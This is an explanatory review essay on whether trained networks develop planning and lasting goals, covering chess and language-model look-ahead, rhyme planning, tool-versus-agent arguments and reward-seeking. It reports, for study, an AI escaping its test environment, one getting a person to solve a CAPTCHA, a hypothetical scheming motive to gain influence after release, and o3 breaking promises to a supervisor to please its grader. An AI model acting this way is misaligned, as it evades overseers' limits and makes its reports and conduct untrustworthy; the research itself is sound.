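Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied only the part of the network that suggests moves. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it gives each legal move in a position a probability. It isn't recurrent, so any look-ahead has to happen within a single pass.

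"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. Most of the tests concern the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. If Leela looks ahead, information about that second move should affect its choice of the first.

They tested this with activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. For each puzzle they made a second position with a small difference, such as an extra pawn, that changed Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the first position, replacing its internal values for one square at a time with those from the second. Replacing the values for the square where the later move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct move by as much as a fall in probability from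 50 to 13 per cent would. Excluding that square, the square where the first move lands and the altered square, the most influential square in each puzzle had less than a third of this effect on average.

One attention head often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million attention values, and setting just that one to zero sharply reduced the probability of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting all the other connections in the same head had much less effect. A probe could also read the later move from Leela's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random parameters, which rules out the possibility that the probe worked out the move itself.

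So Leela uses information about future moves, at least in difficult positions that Jenner and colleagues chose because they were likely to involve look-ahead. They followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several, which is what they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. Cruz found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, although this varies greatly between positions.

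A network that finds the right move by looking ahead may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would choose after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working, but the last layers had replaced the right move with a safer one. In a general set of puzzles, 57 per cent of those that Leela "forgot" in this way involved sacrificing a piece, compared with 26 per cent of those it solved.

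When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, the same change gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. To test whether the training objective caused the failures, they ran the search that produces Leela's training data. On average, that search gave 93.1 per cent of its weight to the correct move, so the objective would have rewarded the right answer. But positions like these probably never came up in training, and a preference for safety that usually works carried over to them. Tuned responses inside Leela can therefore override its internal search when the two disagree.

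### What separates the successes from the failures

These experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain them all.

| Task | Training signal | Recurrent | Variety in training | Does a little look-ahead help? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star graphs, standard training | Correct paths | One of three networks | One shape at a time | No | Shortcut |
| Random graphs | Correct next vertex | No | Mostly short look-ahead | Yes, and a little is usually enough | Fails at longer distances |
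| Balanced graphs | Correct next vertex | No | All distances equally | Yes, and more helps more | Search, on small graphs |
| Sokoban | Reward | Yes | Many levels | Yes | Planning |
| Chess | Results of a tree search | No | Huge range of positions | Yes | Look-ahead, sometimes overruled |

A network can learn to search without reward, since the chess network and the one trained on balanced graphs both learned by imitation. But the chess network imitated the results of a tree search, so it is a weaker example of unprompted search than the Sokoban agent, whose training involved no searcher.

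Recurrence isn't necessary either, since the chess network works without it, and it didn't help Mamba on the star graphs. Recurrence may still have made planning easier for the Sokoban agent, which can refine a plan over several passes and moves. Variety matters in the way the toy model predicted, but only if it includes cases that require search. Random graphs vary a lot, but a network can get most of them right by looking one or two steps ahead.

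The explanation that best fits these results is that gradient descent finds a search procedure when partial versions of it are useful. On a star graph of fixed size, a network that traces most of the path back still can't do better than guess the first move. In chess, looking even one move further ahead helps. Sokoban researchers usually reward an agent for each box it gets onto a target, so a plan for one box earns reward before the agent can plan for four. In the balanced graphs, each additional step of look-ahead lets the network solve more of the examples. Training on parity with running totals works for the same reason.

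This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of tasks and networks of very different sizes. The best-controlled evidence comes from comparisons within a single study, where the architecture stayed the same and only the training examples or the order of the answer changed. Those changes turned failure into near-perfect performance. Even if we know that a network can express a search procedure, we can therefore predict little about whether training will find it unless we also know what the training data reward along the way. For tasks such as chess and Sokoban, training evidently can find one without anybody building it in.

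### Planning without a goal outside the task

None of this planning is evidence of a goal that extends beyond the game. The chess network retains nothing from one position to the next, and it seems to pursue a win over a whole game only because somebody gives it a new position each turn. The Sokoban agent has a memory, but its decoded plans concern where boxes will go on one small board. The targets are marked on that board, so the agent doesn't have to remember them. The probes also tested for plans rather than for a stored objective.

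Sandmann and colleagues' change to Leela comes closest to Flint's test, in which someone changes a system's goal and the rest of the system keeps working. They altered how much weight the network gave to safety, and it used its look-ahead to play different moves. But a preference for safe moves concerns how to play chess and has no obvious meaning outside the game.

To find out whether a network has a goal that holds outside its task, researchers would have to test it in a situation where its training habits and its supposed goal lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin away from the end of the level. The studies of Sokoban and Leela instead examined how the networks choose moves within the games they were trained on. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Leela could serve as a test bed for the risks of learned optimisation, and a test that separates habit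 from goal would be a natural place to start.

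## Does learning to predict text produce an agent?

The Sokoban and chess networks learned from play, whereas a large language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next.

People wrote most of the text used to train language models, often to persuade, instruct or get something done, so predicting it often means predicting what an agent will do. But the loss is lowest when a model's predictions match what the agents in the text do, including their mistakes. Suppose a model is trained on records of beginners' chess games, and in a certain position beginners make the same blunder 70 per cent of the time and otherwise play the best move. A model that gives the two moves those probabilities has an average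 loss of 0.61. One that gives the best move 99 per cent and the blunder 1 per cent is better at chess, but its average loss is 3.23.

During pretraining, a model can't reduce its loss by steering the text, because the next token comes from the document whatever the model predicts. Even if the model had a preference for predictable text, it couldn't make the text more predictable.

### Characters and the network that writes them

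According to the simulator view, which alignment researchers have debated since 2022, a model trained to predict text can produce agents without being one. Given the opening of a negotiation, it writes both a buyer who wants a low price and a seller who wants a high one. It will also write a villain's downfall if the story is heading that way, even though the villain wants to win. The model is related to its characters as the rules of the Game of Life are to the patterns on the board. The same rules run every pattern, and they don't favour patterns that are agents.

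This describes a model's output well but doesn't explain how the network produces it. A network could write the buyer's lines by searching for good bargaining moves or by combining a huge number of small verbal patterns.

The network itself might become an agent if it reused its machinery for predicting people to do its own optimising, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested it could. To predict human behaviour, a system might have to run something like human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". They noted that this could apply even to tasks that aren't explicitly about people, as long as people generated the training data, which is true of nearly all text.

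The argument has a gap, since a model can represent a buyer's motives to predict the buyer without adopting them. To become an agent, the network would have to use the machinery that represents motives for an objective of its own, and training would have to favour that use. Training could, for instance, favour a general planner that helps to predict many kinds of text.

If the simulator view is right, a model's goals should change with the text, and it should pursue opposite goals equally well when prompted to. If models reuse machinery for predicting people, we'd expect to find planning components that serve many tasks. In the more worrying version of this view, we'd also expect an objective that stays the same when the characters change. Only that fixed objective would conflict with the simulator view, since a network could have a general planner and still pursue only the goals its prompt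 supplies.

### Preparing for later tokens

When a transformer processes a token, it computes internal values that it can read when it processes later tokens. These values often contain information about tokens it hasn't yet written. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the transformer computes something because it will help later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. Under "breadcrumbs", the transformer computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to also be useful later.

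Ordinary training rewards a network both for predicting the next token and for pre-caching, which means storing information that will help it predict later tokens. When the network predicts the fortieth token badly, gradient descent adjusts how it processes the thirty-ninth token and all the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues removed the adjustments for the earlier tokens and called the result myopic training. A myopic network can still use information from earlier tokens, but it hasn't been trained to store any for later use. If it predicts much worse than an ordinary network, pre-caching must matter.

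They first tried a task designed to require pre-caching. The network reads a stream of random numbers. Usually it only has to repeat the current number, but occasionally it has to compute the sine of ten times each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. It's much easier to compute each sine when the number arrives than to compute ten at once. Ordinary networks learned to compute the sines in advance even when the sum came up at only 1 per cent of steps, so that about 90 per cent of the stored sines were never needed. Their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero.

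On ordinary text the difference was small. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 64-token passages. The loss was 3.28 for the ordinary network, 3.40 for the myopic network, and 5.33 for a network given only the current token. The myopic network therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of having earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

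Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had ordinary pretraining before the myopic training began, so part of their gap might reflect the difficulty of unlearning what they had learned. The passages were also too short to reveal preparation over pages of text. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), how far ahead a network prepares depends on the task it learned. On one task, the information it computed before choosing a token mostly concerned the next few tokens, but on another that required more foresight, the information extended to much later tokens.

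Pre-caching is still far from planning, because the network that stores sines is only storing them for a calculation it may have to do later. It isn't trying to bring anything about.

### A rhyme before its line

Rhyming verse is a better test because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

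Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. To check, they built a more readable stand-in for the network out of features, which are units that often respond to one recognisable concept. They traced which features led to "rabbit", then altered the corresponding values in the real network.

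The features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features made the comparison "like a" more likely, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote different words before the ending "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time. After a line ending in "light", for example, it wrote one ending in "the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

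This resembles Flint's example of a robot that moves a vase to a different spot after someone edits its memory. When the researchers changed the target, the rest of the network wrote towards the new one. By that test, the model has a goal separate from the machinery that pursues it, although the goal is only one word and lasts for a single line.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. We also can't attribute the result to text prediction alone, because Anthropic trained the model further after pretraining.

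### Does the rest of the line lead up to the rhyme?

Later studies of openly available models have complicated these findings. Like the Sokoban researchers, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require more than a successful probe as evidence of planning, since a probe could predict the later output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model has no plan. They require an internal representation that causes the model to write a particular later word, which they call forward planning, and also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for that word, which they call backward planning.

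In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word, models that had chosen "an" correctly did worse. Making those features five times stronger corrected many of the failures.

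Couplets gave a weaker result. The Qwen-3 models mostly wrote the second line without using the rhyme sound, then retrieved it from the earlier text near the end. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced that sound inside the network, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. They then removed the last word from both the original and altered lines and had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered line led up to it no better than the original did.

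Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also changed the rhyme by adjusting the network's internal values, adding the average difference between those for lines that end in one sound and those for lines that end in another. They then deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in that word. Every model chose the right sound more often than chance, even without a line to rhyme with. When the second line had been written with the adjustment, the models chose the new rhyme about as often as they chose the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

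Both groups tested Qwen-3 models but measured different things. Hanna and Ameisen's test left the first line and the push towards the new rhyme in place, which gave the model a direct way to find the ending and could have hidden a small contribution from the second line. Maar and colleagues' test removed that route. Most likely, the words before the rhyme make it somewhat more likely, but the model can usually reach the rhyme without them. Running both tests on the same couplets would show whether this is right.

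It also matters where in the text researchers intervene. Changing the model's internal values for "fright" to resemble those for "pain" is nearly the same as changing the prompt, so the rhyme will change whether or not the model has a plan. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places in three families of models. In the largest model of each family, the values at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than those at the next word. But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. When they replaced its values at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme, it switched to the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. The same change had almost no effect on the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept relying on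 the word they had to rhyme with. The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78, but the contrast between models is large.

Maar and colleagues likewise found a pronounced effect at the line break in only two models, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. The effect appeared both in the versions that had only been pretrained and in those trained further to follow instructions. So learning to predict text can produce a stored plan for a rhyme, even if most models of this size don't use one. Training to follow instructions generally raised the models' planning scores.

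Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is penalised for that one mistake, but the training text then supplies "an" and the model continues from there. Training on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs had a similar problem, because it supplied each correct vertex. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its earlier choices, which puts more pressure on it to plan.

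These studies count somewhat against a general planner, meaning one set of planning machinery that a model reuses across tasks. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried most of the effect of changing the rhyme in the four couplets they analysed, but contributed little when the model planned an answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen also conclude that models learn to plan case by case, starting with common tasks that reduce the loss a lot. But choosing a rhyme or an article doesn't require modelling another person's motives, so the studies didn't test the kind of task where Hubinger and colleagues would expect planning machinery to develop. They also covered fairly small models, and planning improved with size.

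### Tables of shallow circuits

We'd expect piecemeal planning if language models are like giant look-up tables, as an account from March 2026 suggests. In this account, the entries are small circuits instead of stored answers. The network packs an enormous number of them into the same parameters, and each can do only a short calculation before passing its result on. Such a model could be very capable without having agent structure because training did most of the optimising, as Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 for most models.

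The case for this account relies partly on a bottleneck. A network can take only a limited number of steps before it must output a token, and one token holds little information. GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so each one carries at most 16 bits. A planner that had to pass its whole state through one token at every step would struggle.

But a transformer can also read its internal values for earlier tokens. The GPT-2 design that Wu and colleagues used has 12 layers with 768 numbers each, or over 9,000 numbers to draw on for every token. Gemma-3-27B stores a rhyme in these values at the line break and uses it several words later, without writing the plan in the text. Each layer can read only what lower layers computed, though, so long chains of reasoning still depend on written intermediate steps.

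Another reply is that shallow parts can add up to something deep. Each NAND operation in Avida was trivial, yet five of them could perform EQU, and enough of them can carry out any computation with a fixed number of inputs. People also plan with a small short-term memory and many rules of thumb. This reply is hard to answer, and it matters for safety because the account suggests that developers might make a model safe by finding its bad circuits and removing them one by one. If planning comes from the way circuits combine, every circuit could look harmless by itself.

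*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished draft, makes a similar claim about behaviour alone: a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. For example, a model should be far better at chess than at chess with slightly altered rules. But the draft concedes that models can succeed at rare tasks they can break down into common ones. This is a large concession, because breaking an unfamiliar problem into familiar parts is much of what planners do. Unless the theory specifies which combinations of common tasks a model can't perform, it can't rule out a planner.

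The shallow-circuit account is more convincing as a description of how present models learn than as a limit on what they can become. It explains why a model might plan ahead when choosing an article but not when writing a couplet. It doesn't explain why training could never connect such abilities, and the improvement with scale is a reason to keep checking whether it does.

### From a rhyme to a lasting goal

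In at least a few models trained on next-token prediction, an internal representation of a later word shapes the words before it, as when a model plans a rhyme. This is good evidence that such networks can plan ahead as well as improvise. In terms of the five premises, such planning is expressible and reachable, and pretraining can select for it when it improves predictions.

This example doesn't support the premise that the agent's goals extend beyond the task. The prompt asks for a couplet, and the target word matters only until the line is complete. After someone replaces "rabbit" with "green", the network works just as readily towards "green" and shows no sign of keeping its original target. The features involved aren't specific to planning either. Hanna and Ameisen report that these features seem simply to represent the word in whatever context it appears.

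A goal of the network's own would have to persist when the text changes. The internal values computed for one document are gone when the next begins, so the parameters would have to store the goal and make it affect the output in unrelated texts. Researchers could test for this by giving a model many characters with conflicting aims and checking whether some outcome recurs that neither the characters nor the training text would explain. The rhyming experiments don't test for this, since each covers only how the model completes a single couplet.

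A character's goal can also last much longer than a line of text without being the network's own goal. If the text describes someone pursuing a goal, a good predictor will keep that person pursuing it for as long as the text continues. Software that saves the text and keeps prompting the network for the next step could extend the pursuit for days, and if the software also carries out the steps, the character's plans have real effects. The simulator view would still be correct about the network, but the combined system would behave like an agent with a lasting goal.

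## What is selected when models are trained to act?

By late 2026, AI companies were selling language models that write and run software, search the web and work on a single task for hours. These systems behave like agents, but they are weak evidence that agency arises on its own, because developers set out to produce it. Companies reward models for completing long tasks, give them tools, and run them in software that repeatedly prompts them for the next step. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, companies do this because users want it and it makes business sense.

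The same page makes the bolder claim that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, whatever their developers intend. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. In both cases, the model found an unexpected way to do a task people had given it. This shows that the models were resourceful in pursuing assigned goals, but not that they had goals of their own.

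For each finding about today's agents, we need to know where the behaviour came from. It may have come from rewards in training, instructions in a prompt, or human writing that the model copied. Only behaviour with none of these origins would be good evidence of unprompted agency.

### Why tools became agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the economic argument for agents in response to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could remain a tool. Karnofsky's tool works out which action would score best on some measure and shows the answer to a person, whereas an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it ranks routes but doesn't drive the car.

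Gwern first argues that people become the bottleneck as AI improves. Suppose a job takes an AI 90 minutes and a human checker 10. Removing the checker saves 10 per cent of the time. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 19 minutes, and removing the checker saves more than half. At a hundred times the original speed, it saves 92 per cent. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing people, even if accuracy falls somewhat.

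Checking also becomes less useful as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including misclicks, that the opposing program could exploit. Customers also ultimately want an outcome, such as being at their destination, rather than excellent advice on how to drive there.

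The essay's second argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which examples to learn from, or how long to work on a hard problem, learns more from the same resources. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as any tool. But Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of an image to focus on, which doesn't require the network to represent a goal. The argument therefore shows that control over one's own computation is useful, but not whether agent structure is useful too.

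In a 2018 talk on the ideas he published the next year as *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler instead described AI systems as services that perform bounded tasks with bounded time and resources. Together, these services could eventually cover every task, including developing new services, without any one system being an agent with plans for the world. His example of a superintelligent non-agent is a translation system with comprehensive knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives that only turns one string of characters into another. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents. He expected AI systems to present options for the most important decisions, because the people in charge wouldn't want to give up their power.

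Gwern's economic forecast has held up well, since developers now compete to build models that can work unattended for longer. The argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. Much of what current models know comes from predicting a fixed body of text, which is about as tool-like as training can be, and reinforcement learning builds on that knowledge. Gwern partly anticipated this order, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

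Drexler was right that agents would arrive as products with assigned jobs, but less accurate about how companies would build them. He doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea, and asked what reward function could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots. Training models to predict text covered the first two, and a single model now translates, writes code and plans. His translator was also closer to an agent than it seemed, because a language model, like the translator, maps strings to strings and needs only the surrounding software to act.

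The two forecasts conflict less than their titles suggest, because Drexler questioned the scope of agents but never denied that they would be useful. Customers can see whether a job gets done but not whether the system that did it has aims that outlast the job, so the market by itself doesn't select against such aims.

### Two motives with the same reward

Training has the same limitation when it rewards a model only for what the model does. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model to predict which motives would result. They treat a trained AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are internal computations that influence its actions. When a pattern leads to actions that training rewards, it gains influence over later actions. Its success depends on the behaviour it causes and on how likely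 training was to produce the pattern in the first place.

Suppose that three patterns compete for control of a model learning to fix software bugs, and that each round of training multiplies each pattern's influence by its success rate, then rescales the influences to add up to 100 per cent. The starting figures are invented.

| Pattern | Bugs fixed | Influence at the start | Influence after ten rounds |
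|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the first idea | 50% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Get this bug fixed | 90% | 8% | 78% |
| Gain influence after release, and fix bugs now in order to be released | 90% | 2% | 19.5% |

Training has made the lasting goal almost ten times as influential, because it is a good way to get bugs fixed. But the task-bound motive is still exactly four times as influential, and more rounds of the same training won't change that, because both motives produce identical behaviour and the reward can't favour either. If the lasting goal had started with 8 per cent and the task-bound motive with 2, the lasting goal would have ended up four times as influential. Inductive bias, including whatever pretraining left in the network, sets the starting ratio, which counting arguments try to estimate.

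Exact equality is a strong assumption, though. Suppose that thinking about life after release uses up some of the model's limited computation, so that the model fixes 89 per cent of bugs when acting on the lasting goal and 90 per cent when acting on the other motive. The ratio of the other motive to the lasting goal then rises from 4 to 1 to about 12 to 1 after a hundred rounds and 280,000 to 1 after a thousand. An equally small advantage for the lasting goal, perhaps from greater persistence on long tasks, would eventually make it the dominant motive. Nobody has measured these differences in a real model, and which motive has the advantage might depend on the task.

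Motives in real networks also aren't separate parts, each with its own percentage. Gradient descent changes parameters that many patterns share, so strengthening one motive can alter another. Mallen and Shlegeris use the model to distinguish three kinds of motive that could all earn the highest reward: a desire for reward or something closely tied to it, scheming, and a patchwork of motives that together produce the right behaviour. The patchwork need not involve any overall goal.

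Selection continues after training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a customer gives the next job to the instance of a model that completed the last one, while a platform cuts off an instance that breaks a rule. The paper summarises all such procedures by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. Human judges may withhold the reward when completing a task would be wrong. In an isolated test environment where an automated scorer checks only for completion, finishing the task always earns the reward.

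Suppose one task in ten can't be completed without breaking a rule. An automated scorer gives 10 out of 10 to a model that completes every task and 9 to one that respects the rule. Training does then reward the two motives differently, and it favours the one the developers don't want. This is selection for single-mindedness, but it happens because somebody wrote a scoring rule that rewards it, even if only by oversight.

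### How reward changes a network

If training selects models for high reward, we might expect them to end up wanting reward. Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust a network's choices directly. The simplest works like this:

change in parameters = step size × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes the action more likely

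If the average reward is 0.6, an action that earns 1 becomes more likely, with a multiplier of 0.4, and one that earns 0 becomes less likely, with a multiplier of −0.6. The reward determines the size and sign of the change, but it needn't be among the network's inputs, and the formula doesn't make the network represent it.

Turner gives the example of a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin. Its network is processing rubbish and bins when it earns the reward, so training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot may learn that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened computations aimed at the button. Seizing it would also defeat the robot's existing purpose, because the reward would then train it to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

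Turner argues that even if training selects for high reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with high reward. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal square, and the goal square is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, but humans mostly care about other things. As in the bug-fixing example, motives that always lead to the same actions get the same reward, so training can't favour one over another.

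The argument shows that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that it is unlikely. It is weaker for language models, because their pretraining text describes reward and AIs that pursue it. If a model already reasons about what will score well before reinforcement learning begins, training can strengthen that reasoning. In 2022 Turner wrote that he hadn't yet analysed the effect of pretraining, and he has since said that pretraining makes him less sceptical about reward-seeking.

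Designers can also lead a system to value a means for its own sake by rewarding it directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, note that reward functions often combine what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it. If a designer rewards a delivery robot for keeping its battery charged as well as for delivering parcels, the robot may learn to value a charged battery even when no parcels are waiting. This would look like a survival instinct that arose unprompted, although the designer had rewarded charging from the start.

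### Do models pursue a given goal with all their ability?

Before asking whether models have extra goals, researchers can check how hard they pursue the ones they get. This isn't the same as measuring success, since a system may fail because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities and resources towards a given goal. Their measure is

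(actual score − score from random actions) / (score with full use of capabilities − score from random actions)

so 0 means no better than random, and 1 means that the model did everything it could.

In one task, a model had to choose two blocks to build the tallest possible tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure the blocks as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, a single measurement is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, while an average of 16 measurements is off by about 0.2. Random pairs make towers of 15 centimetres on average. If a model could average 18 centimetres by using its full ability but averages 17.1, its goal-directedness is 0.7, because it achieves 2.1 of the possible 3 centimetres of improvement over random choice.

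To estimate how well each model would do if it used its full ability, the researchers first asked it only to measure a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made those errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, or build the towers while some of their actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them.

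Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell well below what its abilities allowed.

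The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable trait. Models at that time were less goal-directed than even simple tasks required, so there was no sign of surplus agency. However, the test covers only goals given in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues note that a habit of finishing quickly, perhaps from earlier training, could compete with those goals. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies.

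Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would be drawn towards something its task didn't require. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, move through small grid mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key.

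About 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, whereas a model with no preference would do so in about half.

Nobody rewarded the model for taking these keys, and the task didn't require them. But the prompt explained what keys were for, and keys are usually worth having in the games and stories people write about. So the model was most likely imitating what it had read, with some help from the prompt. Arghal and colleagues also used probes to read a rough map of the maze and several planned moves from the model's internal values. After the model had reasoned in writing, these values contained less information about the map and more about the next move. The model therefore seems to have the parts of a planner, but its key-taking looks more like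 distraction than the pursuit of a hidden aim.

### Rewarding destinations

The models in the maze studies were already fully trained. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, watched choices take on a direction during training. They trained separate copies of their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, on two simple tasks. In one, the model repeatedly chose which of eight safety tests to run next. In the other, it moved around a ring of twelve steps for checking a physics problem. The reward depended only on which test or step the model chose next, and the prompt didn't show it.

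Song and Zhu asked whether they could assign each option a height so that the model tends to move from higher options to lower ones. Suppose the model is four times as likely to go from A to B as from B to A, and twice as likely to go from B to C as from C to B. If heights explain its choices, it must be eight times as likely to go from A to C as from C to A. A model that tends to go from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A can't fit this pattern, because A would have to be higher than itself.

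The paper's diagram of circling choices turning into a flow down a slope illustrates the theory with five imaginary options. Song and Zhu measured the correlation between the differences in height and the model's preferences for one direction over the other. They estimated the heights from the choices alone, without using the rewards. The correlation rose over eight rounds of training, reaching 0.78 for the safety tests.

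They then added rewards for particular moves, regardless of how good the destination was. The model still learned to earn more reward, but the final correlation fell to 0.46 as these extra rewards outweighed those for destinations. Learning to score well therefore didn't give the choices an overall direction unless the reward favoured the same destinations wherever the model came from.

The model trained on the safety tests hardly changed its choices on the physics task either. Where training rewarded the directed behaviour explains where it appeared and where it didn't. An eight-row table of probabilities could produce the same choices, so the result doesn't show that the model represents a goal.

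The theory behind the experiment also backs up the bug-fixing example. Song and Zhu's training penalises a model for departing too far from its original behaviour. At the ideal result of such training, the new probability of each option is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Two options with the same reward are multiplied by the same number and keep their original ratio. The same holds for different ways of writing the same choice. Training changes how often the model makes that choice but gives no reason to change how it gets there.

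### Working for the grader

A motive that spreads between tasks would be better evidence of surplus agency. A good candidate is the desire to please whatever assigns the score, which is useful in almost any training task. As long as the score rewards what the developers want, this desire produces the same behaviour as the intended motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two motives by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

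Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The second set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copy trained on the second set should break the promise more often than the other if the model follows its developers, and less often if it follows the grader.

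They applied this test to an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, as a percentage of about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

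The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents instead set users against the company, with no grader involved, the models' responses changed comparatively little over training. This control makes it less likely that later versions were just more impressionable.

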